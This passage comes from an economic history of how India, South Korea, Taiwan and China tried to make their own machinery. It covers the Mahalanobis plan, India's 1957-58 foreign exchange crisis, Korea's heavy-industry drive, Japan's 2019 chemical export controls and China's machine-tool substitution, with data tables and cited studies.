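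Hindustan Machine Tools, or HMT, was older and smaller than the Ranchi complex. The government set it up in Bangalore in 1953 with the Swiss company Oerlikon, which provided designs for lathes and trained the staff. HMT later made milling machines, drills and grinders under license from West German, French and Italian companies. It sold general-purpose machines to workshops of every kind, while the Ranchi complex depended on a few very large customers, most of them other state enterprises.

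India was therefore importing at every level of the fertilizer example at once. It bought steel, steelworks and plants to make steelworks equipment, and American grain fed some of the people who built them.

### The exchange crisis of 1957–58

India's planners expected to draw Rs 200 crores from the country's foreign reserves over five years. India used up that amount in the first year. It held its reserves mainly in London, as "sterling balances" left over from British wartime purchases. The figures below come from *The Foreign Exchange Crisis* (Shroff, 1958), a speech by a prominent businessman, and from the Planning Commission's *Fall in Foreign Exchange Reserves*.

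| Date | Sterling balances, Rs crores |
|---|---|
| April 1956 | 746 |
| End of March 1957 | 527 |
| Late September 1957 | 360 |
| April 1958 (official estimate) | about 260 |
| August 1958 | about 200 |

A credit of Rs 61 crores from the International Monetary Fund, part of a $200 million loan, reduced the loss in the first year. Imports rose from about Rs 770 crores in 1955–56 to more than Rs 1,000 crores in 1957–58, while exports fell from about Rs 610 crores to Rs 560 crores, according to India's trade statistics. Machinery and steel accounted for most of the rise in imports, according to The Press' *India's Budget* (1957), a New Zealand newspaper article.

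The Second Five-Year Plan aimed to make machines at home, but it raised machine imports because India had to equip the new plants before they could produce anything. In Mahalanobis's example of a fertilizer factory, more than half the cost was in foreign exchange. A plant that made factory equipment would eventually save foreign exchange, but it would only use foreign exchange for its first five or six years. The Ranchi complex did not open until 1963, two years after the plan ended. The new steelworks also needed steel for their construction before they had made any.

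Investment was rising much faster than exports. In the Rajya Sabha debate *Draft Outline of Third Five Year Plan* (1960), the planning minister told the upper house of Parliament that yearly investment had grown from Rs 850 crores to Rs 1,450 crores over the Second Plan. If only a quarter of the extra Rs 600 crores went on imported equipment and materials, India's import bill would rise by Rs 150 crores a year, equal to a quarter of its export earnings. Raising the share of heavy industry increased the need for imports further, because heavy plants contained more equipment that India could not yet make.

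The government restricted imports in 1957, but this had little immediate effect. ThePrint reports that importers already held unused licenses worth about Rs 435 crores when the restrictions began. The sterling balances fell by Rs 113 crores between mid-June and September 1957, compared with Rs 64 crores in the previous three months. *The Foreign Exchange Situation* (Shenoy, 1958) puts India's outstanding payment commitments in September at Rs 970 crores, against reserves of Rs 353 crores, though future export receipts would cover some of those commitments.

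Indian law also required the central bank to back the currency with a minimum amount of gold and foreign assets. In November 1957, members of Parliament debated lowering the minimum, which was Rs 400 crores, or 300 crores with the government's permission (Parliament of India, *Resolution re Reserve Bank of India (Amendment) Ordinance*, 1957). Lowering it freed reserves to pay for imports. In the first seven months of 1958, India drew an average of Rs 4.09 crores a week from its sterling balances, down from 7.2 crores a year earlier, according to an Indian statement in the World Bank archives.

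Indians disagreed about the cause of the exchange crisis. B. R. Shenoy, an economist who had dissented from the plan in 1955, blamed the government for creating money to pay for investment that exceeded the country's savings. He argued that the new money raised incomes, people spent more on imports and on goods that India could have exported, and the reserves fell. He noted that other countries had developed without an exchange crisis. Shroff blamed a serious underestimate of the plan's foreign exchange needs. He also blamed the closure of the Suez Canal, higher freight charges, machinery that arrived early, and import licenses totaling nearly Rs 2,000 crores from 1955 onward.

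The large share of machinery and steel in the extra imports suggests that investment directly caused most of the damage. Both this and the fall in exports are compatible with Shenoy's view that the investment was too large for the country's savings. But a country that saved enough in rupees could still have run out of dollars. If Indians had bought less cloth, the government would still have had to find foreign buyers for the spare cloth before it could import a rolling mill.

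Foreign aid kept the plan going. *Time* magazine estimated that India needed another $500 million to $600 million within eighteen months to finish even the most essential projects. In August 1958 the World Bank brought together a group of lending countries, later known as the Aid India Consortium. The government kept the import controls, cut planned public spending to about Rs 4,500 crores and protected a "core" that included the steelworks. Bhagwati and Srinivasan (1975), in *An Overview*, trace two lasting policies to these years, the licensing of industrial investment and exchange control over all current transactions. Under exchange control, firms needed a license to import machines, materials or consumer goods.

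### Results against the targets

India reached the Second Plan's investment target but not its income target. Mahalanobis put the investment rate at the start of the Third Plan at 11% of national income. National income rose from Rs 108.0 billion to Rs 130.1 billion at constant prices, or about 20%, against a target of 25%. Growth averaged 3.8% a year on these figures, though other estimates range from 3.5% to about 4.3%.

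Finished steel output nearly doubled, from 1.3 million to about 2.4 million tons, but the target was 4.3 million. The three new steelworks had only begun production in 1959 and were still far from full output. India's annual production of machine tools grew from almost nothing, less than Rs 1 crore, to more than Rs 5 crores. Millennium Post reports that fertilizer plants and projects in heavy electrical equipment, mining and foundries fell behind schedule, and that India missed its targets for some kinds of machinery.

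Mahalanobis's own table shows where the plan fell short of the model.

| | Draft of 1955 | Result, 1956–61 | Estimate for 1961–66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of investment in capital goods | about a third | 36% | 39% |
| Yearly income added per rupee, capital goods | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Yearly income added per rupee, consumer goods | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Yearly income added per rupee, all investment | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

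Investment in capital goods yielded little more than half what he had assumed, probably partly because many plants were still under construction in 1961 and had yielded nothing yet. But such delays matter in this model because they postpone the gains in consumption. If one country puts 36% of its investment into capital goods and another puts in 10%, the first country's consumption overtakes the second's in year 14 with the draft's yields, but in year 24 with the yields India achieved.

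Mahalanobis nevertheless thought the model had proved fairly reliable, because it gave a national income of Rs 129.7 billion for 1960–61, very close to the actual figure. But he had calculated this with the yields India actually achieved, so the close match shows mainly that the arithmetic was right. With the yields he assumed in 1955, the same formula gives about Rs 139 billion.

For the Third Plan, he expected the yields to recover, and the model projected growth of more than 5% a year. Income instead grew by about 2.4% a year. India fought wars with China in 1962 and Pakistan in 1965, and the monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966.

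### Machine plants without orders

The Ranchi complex began production just as demand for its products collapsed. After the 1965 war the United States suspended aid. Food imports reached about 10 million tons in 1966. The government devalued the rupee, postponed the Fourth Plan until 1969 and cut public investment. India made about as much steel in 1970 as in 1965.

A machinery plant suffers more from such a pause than a steelworks does. If steel output stops growing, the steelworks can still sell as much as before, but a company that equips new steelworks loses nearly all its orders except those for repairs and replacements. The Ranchi complex could stay fully employed only if the steel industry added a million tons of capacity every year. It worked far below capacity in the late 1960s and the 1970s, as did Indian makers of railway wagons and other heavy equipment.

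This cannot happen in the Feldman and Mahalanobis models, because they assume that the government installs every machine the economy makes. Balakrishnan (2007), in *The Recovery of India*, considers this assumption the model's main flaw. The model describes a command economy, where the government can enforce investment, but private Indian firms invested only when they expected profits. The slump after 1965 was worse than his criticism implies, because the state was the main customer for heavy machinery and it too stopped buying. A state can run short of money, food and foreign exchange while its machine plants have plenty of spare capacity.

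Management made things worse at Ranchi. The complex took years to master unfamiliar designs, and late deliveries encouraged customers to look elsewhere. It still equipped much of the state steelworks at Bokaro, which the Soviet Union also supported, and later built large structures for India's space program, including equipment for a launch pad. But it has lost money in most years, and by 2023 its employees had gone more than a year without regular pay.

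HMT did much better at first. In the early 1960s it used its profits to build more factories and began making watches with the Japanese company Citizen. When machine-tool orders fell after 1966, it could turn to other products, including tractors and printing presses.

HMT ran into trouble later, when factories around the world switched to computer-controlled machine tools. Import restrictions had given Indian producers little reason to keep up. After India opened its economy in 1991, HMT lost customers to foreign suppliers and to private Indian firms that had adopted the new technology sooner. The government closed HMT's watch and tractor businesses in 2016. The machine-tool subsidiary survived, but as a small, loss-making company.

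### Faults of the model and faults of policy

Vakil and Brahmananda's complaint about the shortage of wage goods applies to farm policy as well as to the model. Scroll.in reports that spending on irrigation fell in absolute terms, although the planners had estimated that India's need for grain would double in ten years. Doubling in ten years takes growth of about 7% a year, but the Planning Commission thought the farm programs it was funding could raise output by only 15% in five years, or less than 3% a year.

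Some officials hoped that land reform and village cooperatives would close the gap at little cost, but land reform went slowly. According to the *3rd Five Year Plan*, the Second Plan spent about Rs 290 crores on agricultural production programs, a third of what it had allotted to industry and mining. In *The Fourth Plan*, Maganlal (1965) blamed inflation on the shortage of wage goods and complained that heavy industry had consumed too much foreign exchange. American grain on easy terms filled the gap for a decade, which reduced the pressure to change course.

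Shenoy (1955) objected mainly to the size of the plan, warning that investing more than the country's real resources allowed would bring either uncontrolled inflation or physical controls of the kind that communist governments used. Prices rose, though not uncontrollably, and the controls arrived in 1957. The prediction was good, but it does not show that the money went to the wrong industries. A plan of the same size that built textile mills with imported looms would also have strained the reserves, though perhaps less, since mills start producing sooner and can export some of their cloth.

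Jagdish Bhagwati and Padma Desai's 1970 book *India: Planning for Industrialization* mainly criticized the government's controls on industry. Officials decided which firms could expand and by how much. They usually refused import licenses for anything an Indian firm could make, whatever its price or quality. An Indian manufacturer could therefore sell a poor machine at a high price, and every factory that had to buy it became less productive. In the model's terms, the import rule lowered the yield on investment throughout the economy.

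The controls also kept new factories idle. A factory built to replace imports of a finished product often still needed imported materials. ODI, a British research institute, described Indian factories that could not run at full capacity because there was no foreign exchange to buy these materials. The factories had reduced India's dependence on foreign finished goods but made it dependent on foreign materials. If the materials did not arrive, the country got neither the product nor any return on the factory's imported machines.

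Licensing was partly connected to Mahalanobis's model, though his equations did not include it. Bhagwati and Srinivasan argue that a plan based on such a model encouraged officials to determine and control the pattern of investment, and that the foreign exchange crisis then strengthened this tendency. The model calculates how much investment each sector should receive. Where private firms own many of the factories, a government that treats these figures as binding needs a way to stop firms from investing elsewhere. India could have used taxes and subsidies, or devalued the rupee to encourage exports and discourage imports, but until 1966 it relied mostly on permits.

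Sukhamoy Chakravarty criticized the logic of the model in the 1950s and later advised the government on planning. In *Development Planning: The Indian Experience* (1987), he defended the strategy as a reasonable response to what planners knew at the time about India's savings, industrial capacity and export prospects. He attributed the later trouble more to weak agriculture, poor execution, and the state's failure to save enough to keep investing.

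Balakrishnan also defends the strategy, despite his criticism of the missing demand. He cites a statistical study by Hatekar and Dongre, which found that the most significant change in India's growth during the twentieth century came around 1950. The economy had barely grown in the last decades of British rule, and then grew by about 4% a year for a decade and a half. But the timing is weak evidence for the effect of machine plants in particular, because the change came several years before the Second Plan. A newly independent government that built irrigation, roads and schools would probably have raised growth under many different plans.

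The evidence is strongest against the model's assumptions that new capital-goods plants would be as productive as Mahalanobis expected and that the economy would always install whatever they made. It is much weaker against the general idea that a large country short of foreign exchange should learn to make machines. HMT was selling machine tools at a profit within about ten years of its founding, and its later decline followed decades of little competition. South Korea and Taiwan, which paid for foreign machines with exports, exposed their manufacturers to foreign customers much earlier.

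### Buying machines in the 2020s

In the mid-2020s India still imported roughly half of its new machine tools, by value, with China, Japan, Germany, Taiwan and South Korea among the main suppliers. Its own industry, now mostly private, makes many standard computer-controlled lathes and milling centers. India depends on foreign suppliers for many of the most precise machines, and its manufacturers depend on them for parts such as electronic controllers, precision bearings and the guides along which cutting heads slide. The import figure counts only finished machines, so the imported share is larger when these parts are included.

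Foreign exchange no longer limits how much machinery India can buy abroad. Its reserves stood at more than $600 billion in 2025, and exports of software and other services bring in far more than tea and jute ever did. But sellers' restrictions can still delay a factory. In October 2024 India's commerce minister complained to the German vice-chancellor that China was holding up tunnel-boring machines that a German company had made there for Indian projects.

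In January 2025 the news site Rest of World reported that Chinese authorities were delaying specialized equipment bound for the Indian factories of Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles most iPhones. It also reported that Foxconn had stopped sending Chinese staff to those factories. In July Bloomberg reported that officials in Beijing had verbally encouraged regulators and local governments to limit exports of equipment and technology to India and Southeast Asia, possibly to keep manufacturers from moving out of China. By then Foxconn had told hundreds of Chinese engineers to leave its Indian plants. Because the instructions were verbal, Indian buyers could not look up which machines they covered or apply for an exemption.

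In August 2025 Indian officials said that China's foreign minister had promised to address India's needs for fertilizer, rare earths and tunnel-boring machines. Rare earths go into the magnets of many electric motors, including those that drive machine tools. Mahalanobis had used fertilizer as his example of something India could stop importing if it planned 15 years ahead.

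## South Korea and Taiwan: growth on imported machines

South Korea and Taiwan had few machine makers in 1960, and they grew quickly by buying their machinery abroad. In 1970 South Korea imported about $590 million of machinery and vehicles, probably well over half of what it invested in such equipment. The exact share is uncertain because the import figure includes parts that Korean factories assembled into radios and other goods for export. Taiwan also imported most of its machinery. Japan was the main supplier to both, providing roughly half of their imported machines.

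The two governments' trade statistics show how fast the money to pay for machines grew.

| | South Korea, 1970 | South Korea, 1980 | Taiwan, 1970 | Taiwan, 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports, $ billion | 0.8 | 17.5 | 1.5 | 19.8 |
| Share of world exports | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Share of imports that came from Japan | 41% | 26% | 43% | 27% |

A few products earned most of the export income. In 1970 textiles and clothing made up about 41% of South Korea's exports, and plywood and wigs about 11% each. Taiwan exported mainly sugar and rice in the 1950s, but by 1970 textiles and clothing made up about 30% of its exports, followed by electrical goods.

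Export earnings limited how many machines India could import in 1957, which held the country back. In South Korea, that limit kept rising because export earnings grew by about 25% a year in the 1970s, after adjusting for American inflation. The capital stock grew more slowly than that. Foreign loans paid for still more machines, and people came from the farms to run them.

Gross exports overstate what a country can spend on machinery, since some of the money goes on imported materials. If a mill exports $100 of plywood made from $60 of imported logs, it earns only $40 of foreign exchange, and it can't earn even that without the logs. In the 1960s South Korea exempted exporters from most of its import restrictions, whatever they made (Lane 2025, *Manufacturing Revolutions*). Meanwhile, Indian factories stood idle for lack of imported materials.

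### Why a small economy can sell so few things

Bhagwati and Chakravarty warned that a country that exports more may have to lower its prices. How far they fall depends largely on its share of the market. If a country doubles its exports of a good while other producers sell as much as before and the world's total spending on the good stays the same, the price falls more when the country's initial share is larger.

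| Country's share of world sales at the start | Fall in price | Rise in export earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 10% | 9% | 82% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% | none |

The country with 1% of the market nearly doubles its earnings. In practice it would do slightly better, because some competitors would cut their output when the price fell. It doesn't need to develop a wide range of exports, as long as it can make one or two things that the rest of the world buys in large amounts.

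South Korea and Taiwan were small in world trade, but much larger in some of their chosen products. The United States responded by negotiating limits on their synthetic textiles in 1971 and on their shoes in 1977. South Korea's wig exports declined soon after 1970. The two economies kept growing partly because they moved to new products, such as televisions and ships. If several large countries had followed the same path at once, they would have run into falling prices and import quotas much sooner.

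South Korea's small size also made it easier to buy machinery abroad. Its machinery imports in 1970 were less than 1% of world machinery trade, so Japanese, American and West German builders could fill the orders from plants they already had. Machine tools were still needed to make machine tools, but that work was done abroad, in cities such as Nagoya and Stuttgart, so South Korea could skip the years of lower consumption in Feldman's model.

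### How few countries make the world's machines

Most countries still buy much of their equipment from a small group of producers. Mutreja, Ravikumar and Sposi (2017) report in *Capital Goods Trade, Relative Prices, and Economic Development* that ten countries make almost 80% of the world's capital goods, while sixteen account for 80% of world income. Malawi imports 14 times as much equipment as it produces, Australia almost twice as much, and the United States just over half as much.

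Eaton and Kortum, in *Trade in capital goods* (2001), found that the big equipment exporters also do most of the world's research and development. Equipment costs more in other countries, and they estimated that differences in its price relative to other goods explain about 25% of the differences in productivity between countries. They attributed about half of this effect to trade barriers, which in such studies include distance and transport costs as well as tariffs.

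Their data covered each country's equipment production and its trade with every other country. They inferred equipment prices from trade rather than from price surveys, using a model in which each country is better at making some machines than others, and buyers get each type from whoever can deliver it most cheaply. If a country buys little from efficient foreign producers, the model implies that something makes those producers' machines expensive there.

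In models of this kind, a supplier's share of a country's spending is proportional to (*cost* × *barrier*)^(−*θ*), where *θ* is higher when producers differ less in what they are good at. The average price of equipment is the sum of these terms across all suppliers, raised to the power −1/*θ* and multiplied by a constant. In an invented example, *θ* is 4, machines cost 2 to make at home and 1 abroad, and trade barriers add 50% to the price of foreign machines.

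| | Share of machinery imported | Average price of machinery |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0% | 2.00 |
| Trade with the barrier | 76% | 1.40 |
| Trade without the barrier | 94% | 0.98 |

Even with the barrier, trade lets the country buy 43% more machinery with the same money than a closed economy could. Without the barrier, it can buy about twice as much as a closed economy. The price of machinery is then slightly below the foreign cost because the country still makes the few types of machine it makes best.

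The economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found that equipment cost about the same in rich and poor countries in price surveys, whereas the prices Eaton and Kortum had inferred were higher in poor countries. Equipment was expensive in poor countries only relative to food, haircuts and other consumption, which were cheap there. Hsieh and Klenow concluded that trade barriers could not explain much of the difference in investment.

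Mutreja and colleagues built a model of 102 countries that matches the surveyed prices and still gives trade a large role. In their model, poor countries face higher trade barriers but pay about the same for equipment as rich countries, because low wages offset their inefficiency in making it. Removing all barriers to trade in capital goods would cut the ratio of incomes between the richest and poorest tenths of countries from about 28 to almost 17. Cheaper equipment and the extra investment it encourages would, on their own, lower the ratio only to about 24. More of the gain comes from poor countries moving workers and capital from inefficient machine production to other uses.

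That result counts against an economy making all its own machines when it does not have to. But these studies compare how rich countries eventually become, not how fast they grow once they get there, and a model with free trade everywhere is very different from any country's experience. Mutreja and colleagues also cite Hsieh's comparison of India and Argentina. When India lowered its barriers to foreign machinery in the 1990s, capital goods became relatively cheaper, and both machinery imports and the investment rate rose. When Argentina restricted such imports after the Great Depression, the relative price of capital goods rose and the investment rate fell.

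Import data can substitute for missing investment statistics. Caselli and Wilson (2004), in *Importing technology*, used each country's imports of nine kinds of equipment to estimate what kinds it was installing. They used this method mainly for countries outside a group of fifteen that did about 90% of the world's research and development. That group included Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan.

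### South Korea's heavy and chemical industry drive

In January 1973 President Park Chung-hee's government began to develop more of the industries needed to make machines at home, mainly for military reasons. In 1969 President Nixon had announced that America's Asian allies would have to do more of their own fighting, and South Korea had no arms industry to supply its defense against the North. Its first attempts to make weapons failed partly because the materials and parts were not good enough. The government therefore chose six industries that supply others: steel, nonferrous metals, machinery, ships, electronics and petrochemicals.

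Foreign lenders had doubted earlier versions of the idea, and in 1969 the World Bank helped block a steelworks, arguing that South Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". The government went ahead with Japanese money and equipment. The first stage of the Pohang works opened in 1973 with a capacity of about a million tons a year, the same size as India's three state steelworks.

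The drive relied mainly on cheap credit. Lane reports that subsidized "policy loans" made up half of all domestic credit and cost about 5 percentage points less than ordinary loans. Favored industries could also choose between a five-year tax holiday, a tax credit for machinery and faster depreciation. They paid little or no duty on the imports they needed, and exemptions averaged about 80% for key industries. The government was subsidizing imported machines to make more machines at home, and machinery imports rose to about $5 billion by 1980.

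Lane estimated the drive's effect by comparing targeted industries with other manufacturing industries from 1967 to 1986, using 1972 as the base year. If output rose fourfold in targeted industries and twofold in the rest, for example, the estimated effect would be a doubling. This method relies on the assumption that the two groups would have grown alike without the drive. Their similar growth between 1967 and 1972 supports that assumption but does not prove it. The lenders' refusals also suggest that outsiders did not expect the targeted industries to grow rapidly on their own.

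| Outcome after 1973 | Targeted industries relative to others |
|---|---|
| Output | +128% |
| Materials used | +109% |
| Investment | +81% |
| Employment | +64% |
| Value added per worker | +17% |
| Prices | −10% |

The targeted industries' extra output came mostly from adding workers, machines and materials, and less from using them better. The gap between these industries and the others persisted after Park's assassination in 1979, when the government withdrew most of the support. Lane found no sign that investment fell in the other industries, and those that bought a lot from the targeted ones also expanded.

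The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. The table's estimates use finely divided industries, whose data begin only in 1970. With broader categories, whose data go back to 1967, the estimated output effect falls to about 77%, and the investment effect is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The study also finds a shift toward heavy industry after 1973 when it compares South Korea's export pattern with those of other countries.

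Other economists had judged the drive more harshly, and some argued it held back exports. The new estimates weaken that criticism, since heavy industry reached the government's target of half of all exports by 1983, only three years late. But they measure how much the targeted industries gained relative to others, not whether the country would have been richer if the same cheap credit had gone elsewhere.

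A private company built an enormous plant at Changwon to make power-station equipment, but it had so few orders in 1980 that the government took it over. Like the Ranchi complex, the plant depended on a state customer, but its customer, the state electricity company, kept ordering equipment for new power stations, many of them nuclear. The plant now belongs to the Doosan group and exports reactor parts.

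### Taiwan's machine-tool makers

Taiwan's government also built a steelworks and petrochemical plants in the 1970s, but the machine-tool industry grew mainly out of small private workshops, many around the city of Taichung. They started with cheap, simple lathes, drills and milling machines, often copied from foreign models. They sold these to other small workshops in Taiwan and Southeast Asia, which did not need the precision that an aircraft factory does.

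The industry became a well-known case in development economics through Amsden's *The division of labour is limited by the type of market* (1977). The title reworks Adam Smith's principle that the extent of the market limits the division of labor. A shop that makes only gears needs enough customers for gears, but the kind of gears they want also matters. In a sequel about the 1970s, *The Division of Labour Is Limited by the Rate of Growth of the Market* (1985), Amsden argued that firms can also win a larger market as they specialize and improve.

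A Taiwanese machine-tool company typically designs and assembles its machines but buys the castings, gears, spindles and sheet-metal covers from specialists nearby. *Taiwan's SME System Reconsidered* finds that such networks of small firms have survived in machine tools, bicycles and car parts, even though large companies dominate Taiwan's chip industry. Sharing suppliers reduces one of the main costs of making machines without imports, because a gear-cutting machine that would stand idle for most of the week in one company's factory can serve twenty companies from a specialist's workshop.

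Exports enlarged the market further. Taiwan has long sold most of its machine tools abroad, and by 1987 it was selling so many in the United States that the American government had persuaded it to limit shipments. A closed economy of Taiwan's size would have supported far fewer specialists.

Taiwan and South Korea still import some of the machine tool parts that are hardest to make. The most common example is the numerical controller, the computer that directs a machine's motors. Builders in both countries fit many of their machines with controllers from the Japanese companies Fanuc and Mitsubishi Electric or from Siemens of Germany. A controller with its motors and drives can make up a fifth or more of a machine's cost. Builders also buy many high-precision spindle bearings from Japan and Germany. Taiwan now makes some other difficult parts itself, and its company Hiwin is one of the world's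 largest makers of the screws and guides that position a cutting head.

Machine builders sometimes import controllers even when local engineers could make them. Taiwanese companies sell their own controllers, especially for simpler machines. But factory workers around the world know how to program a Fanuc controller, and repair service is usually available, so an exporter may lose customers by fitting an unfamiliar one. If foreign supplies stopped, some builders could switch to local controllers and accept worse machines or lower sales. Precision bearings would be harder to replace because they need specialized plants.

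### Japan's export controls of 2019

In July 2019 Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korea still imported to make chips and screens: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits on them; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for flexible screens. Japan said that South Korea had handled sensitive goods improperly. News media described the move as retaliation for South Korean court rulings ordering Japanese companies to compensate people they had forced to work during the Second World War.

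Under the measure, exporters that had been able to ship under a general license needed a separate one for each contract, according to the Japanese export-control organization CISTEC. This was not a ban, but an application could take about three months, and the government could refuse it.

Figures for dependence on Japan vary with how finely one defines the product. The table compares the figures in CGTN's *What materials Tokyo put on export restriction list to S. Korea?* (2019) with those in Makioka and Zhang's *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (2024), which uses broader customs categories.

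| Chemical | Japan's share of South Korean imports, January–May 2019 | Japan's share in broader categories, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 44% | 32% |
| Photoresist | 92% | 88% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 94% | 21% |

The photoresist figures are close, but they combine different grades, so a country can look well supplied and still have only one source of the grade it needs. Japan restricted only the type used with extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest circuits. That type made up less than 1% of its customs category by weight and cost about $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram, compared with an average of $150 for South Korea's photoresist imports from Japan.

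South Korea's chip exports depended on chemical imports worth far less. Even in the broader categories, South Korea bought only about $510 million of the three chemicals from Japan in 2018, when it exported about $127 billion of chips. If chip factories needed a fixed amount of hydrogen fluoride per chip and could get it only from Japan, losing 97% of the supply would have cut their output by 97%.

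Makioka and Zhang estimate that Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell by about 97% in the third quarter of 2019. But a month after the controls began, The Japan News' *South Korean firms suddenly scrambling* (2019) reported no noticeable effect on production in either country. Press reports said chip makers had enough in stock for one to three months, and the firms were buying more and looking for other suppliers. Stocks could not have lasted long, because hydrogen fluoride is toxic and corrosive and therefore hard to store in quantity.

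Substitutes arrived within months. South Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride hardly changed because purchases from Taiwan and the United States increased. By January 2021, according to the Korean technology newspaper ETNews, the Korean company SoulBrain had doubled its planned output of high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride, and another, SK Materials, had succeeded in making the gas. Imports from Japan were still low in May 2021, when Makioka and Zhang's data end.

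South Korea turned to Belgium for photoresist. The value of its Belgian imports rose about tenfold in the third quarter of 2019, mostly because the material it bought was much more expensive. News reports named the supplier as a joint venture between the Belgian research center IMEC and JSR, a Japanese chemical company. Samsung was therefore still relying on Japanese technology, though from a factory outside the jurisdiction of Japan's licensing office. Japan soon relaxed its control on photoresist exports. *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea* (Shilov, 2019) reported that December that exporters could again get a license covering three years of shipments. Trade in fluorinated polyimide showed no clear change.

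The evidence of wider damage is weaker. Makioka and Zhang found that South Korea's imports of chip-making equipment from the Netherlands and Germany fell by more than 97% in the third quarter of 2019 relative to other imports. They suggest that chip makers may have postponed buying machines because they were unsure of getting the chemicals. But weak demand for memory chips that year would also have led companies to delay new equipment. A single machine can cost more than $100 million, so a few delayed deliveries can sharply reduce a quarter's imports. Chip exports also dipped at the end of 2019, but Makioka and Zhang do not treat that as firm evidence either.

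South Korea got through the dispute partly because plants in other countries could already make what it needed, and partly because Japan kept granting some licenses. A closed economy would have had only its stocks and its own chemical companies. SoulBrain and SK Materials show that such companies can respond quickly when they already make a similar product. Building a photoresist industry from nothing would have taken much longer and required its own special chemicals and test equipment.

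Japan lifted the controls on all three chemicals in March 2023. By then South Korea was buying less than a tenth of its imported hydrogen fluoride from Japan, but still roughly three quarters of its imported photoresist. ETNews reported that imports of photoresist and fluorinated polyimide from Japan had risen in 2020 despite the controls, because the chip industry was booming. Korean and foreign companies have since begun making extreme ultraviolet photoresist in South Korea.

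Refining hydrogen fluoride at home still left South Korea dependent on foreign suppliers for the raw material. Refiners start from a cruder acid, which chemical plants make from the mineral fluorite and sulfuric acid, and China is the world's largest producer of this cruder acid. ETNews warned in November 2019 that China could become a bigger threat to South Korea's chip industry than Japan, because Japan itself imported the raw material and only refined it.

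## China's effort to replace imported machine tools and chip equipment

China supplies raw material to South Korea's chip industry, but its own most advanced chip factories rely on foreign machines. It accounts for around 30% of world manufacturing output, according to *Made in China 2025* (2026), a review by New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT). China also tried to be self-reliant under Mao, but it had little trade to lose then. Since 2015, it has tried to replace foreign machinery while remaining the world's largest exporter.

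Foreign exchange does not constrain China as it did India in 1957. China's machine-tool industry, including makers of parts and cutting tools, exported $23.2 billion of goods in 2025 and imports in the same categories were $10.3 billion, according to Chinese trade-association figures in AMT's *China Posts Record Auto and Machine Tool Output* (2026). China is instead limited by which machines foreign governments let their companies sell, and it in turn restricts sales of some equipment to India.

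China's plan for 2026–30 promises to "adopt unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and four other fields, according to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. The Communist Party used the same phrase in its proposals of October 2025, and Trivium China noted in *Beijing vows "extraordinary measures" for tech self-sufficiency* (2025) that nobody yet knew what it meant. None of the plan's 20 headline indicators measures self-sufficiency.

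Chinese planners call machine tools "industrial mother machines", but the Chinese term is broader than the English one. *Ten-Year Achievements and Future Prospects* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review in a Chinese engineering journal, uses it to cover forging presses, casting and welding equipment, 3D printers, controllers and even abrasives.

### Machine tools by grade

China's dependence on imported machine tools fell from 35.7% in 2012 to 21.1% in 2024, according to Chen and colleagues. The consultancy InterChina gave the same 2012 figure for imports as a share of consumption, but thought the true dependence was higher. Such trade figures count machines that foreign companies build in China, including those of Japan's Mazak and Tsugami, as domestic.

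The overall figure combines very different machines. Engineers grade computer-controlled machine tools partly by how many axes, or directions of movement, they control at once. A basic machine controls two or three, enough for simple flat parts, and a mid-range one controls three or four. A five-axis machine can also tilt the tool or the part while cutting, so it can shape a turbine blade or a ship's propeller. The consultancy CIC estimated domestic suppliers' market shares for a draft prospectus on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong stock exchange's filing site, and updated some of the estimates in *China's CNC Machine Tool Industry Report* (2026).

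| Type of machine | Share of Chinese market, 2024 | Domestic share, 2024 | Domestic share, 2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic and mid-range | 91% | over 75% | over 77% | |
| Five-axis, all types | 9% | 55% | 59.5% | over 78% by 2030 |
| The two hardest five-axis types | 1% | 38% | | 51.5% in 2029 |

CIC did not separate basic machines from mid-range ones, but Caixin's *Tech Self-Reliance, AI Take Spotlight in China's Five-Year Plan* (2025) describes domestic supply as sufficient in both. Foreign suppliers still held about a quarter of the market for these machines by value, so the description presumably means China could make them if it had to.

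The trade publication All About Industries puts the domestic share of high-quality computer-controlled machines at only about 20%, far below CIC's estimate. Part of the gap probably arises because CIC counts every five-axis machine, including the small, cheaper ones that electronics factories use. The company preparing to sell its shares also paid for CIC's work. Even CIC's estimate is well short of the target in the government's 2015 roadmap, which was more than 80% of the high-end market by 2025.

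At a Shanghai trade fair in April 2026, a German parts supplier estimated that Chinese machines could meet around 90% of market demand (Jiang 2026, *From Istanbul to Shanghai, buyers chase China's machine tool boom*). But engineers at a car-parts company in Hubei told Jiang that they still used imported machines for key work because those were more stable and precise.

### Controllers, spindles, guides and bearings

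A machine built in China may still have foreign parts where precision matters most. Chen and colleagues write that China still imports high-precision bearings and the grating scales and encoders that measure a machine's position. German, Japanese and Taiwanese brands dominate the upper end of the market for ball screws and linear guides, according to Daxue Consulting's *China's machine tools industry*.

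| Part | Function | Chinese supply |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical controller | directs the motors | good for ordinary machines; five-axis models now sell in quantity |
| Spindle | spins the cutting tool or the part | widely available, but the most precise ones need high-precision bearings |
| Linear guides and ball screws | carry and position the moving parts | strong at the lower end, weak at the top |
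| Precision bearings | keep the spindle running true | imported for the highest grades |
| Grating scales and encoders | measure position | imported for the highest grades |

Of these parts, only controllers have a well-known official figure. In 2022 China's industry ministry said Chinese companies supplied 31.9% of the high-end controllers in domestic machines, up from less than 1% before a national research project began in 2009.

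Replacing imported machines with domestic ones can increase imports of parts. In 2025 China's imports of metal-cutting machines fell by 1%, but its imports of controllers rose by almost 17%, to $1.05 billion. Chinese factories built about 25% more metal-cutting machines that year, so they may well have used fewer imported controllers per machine.

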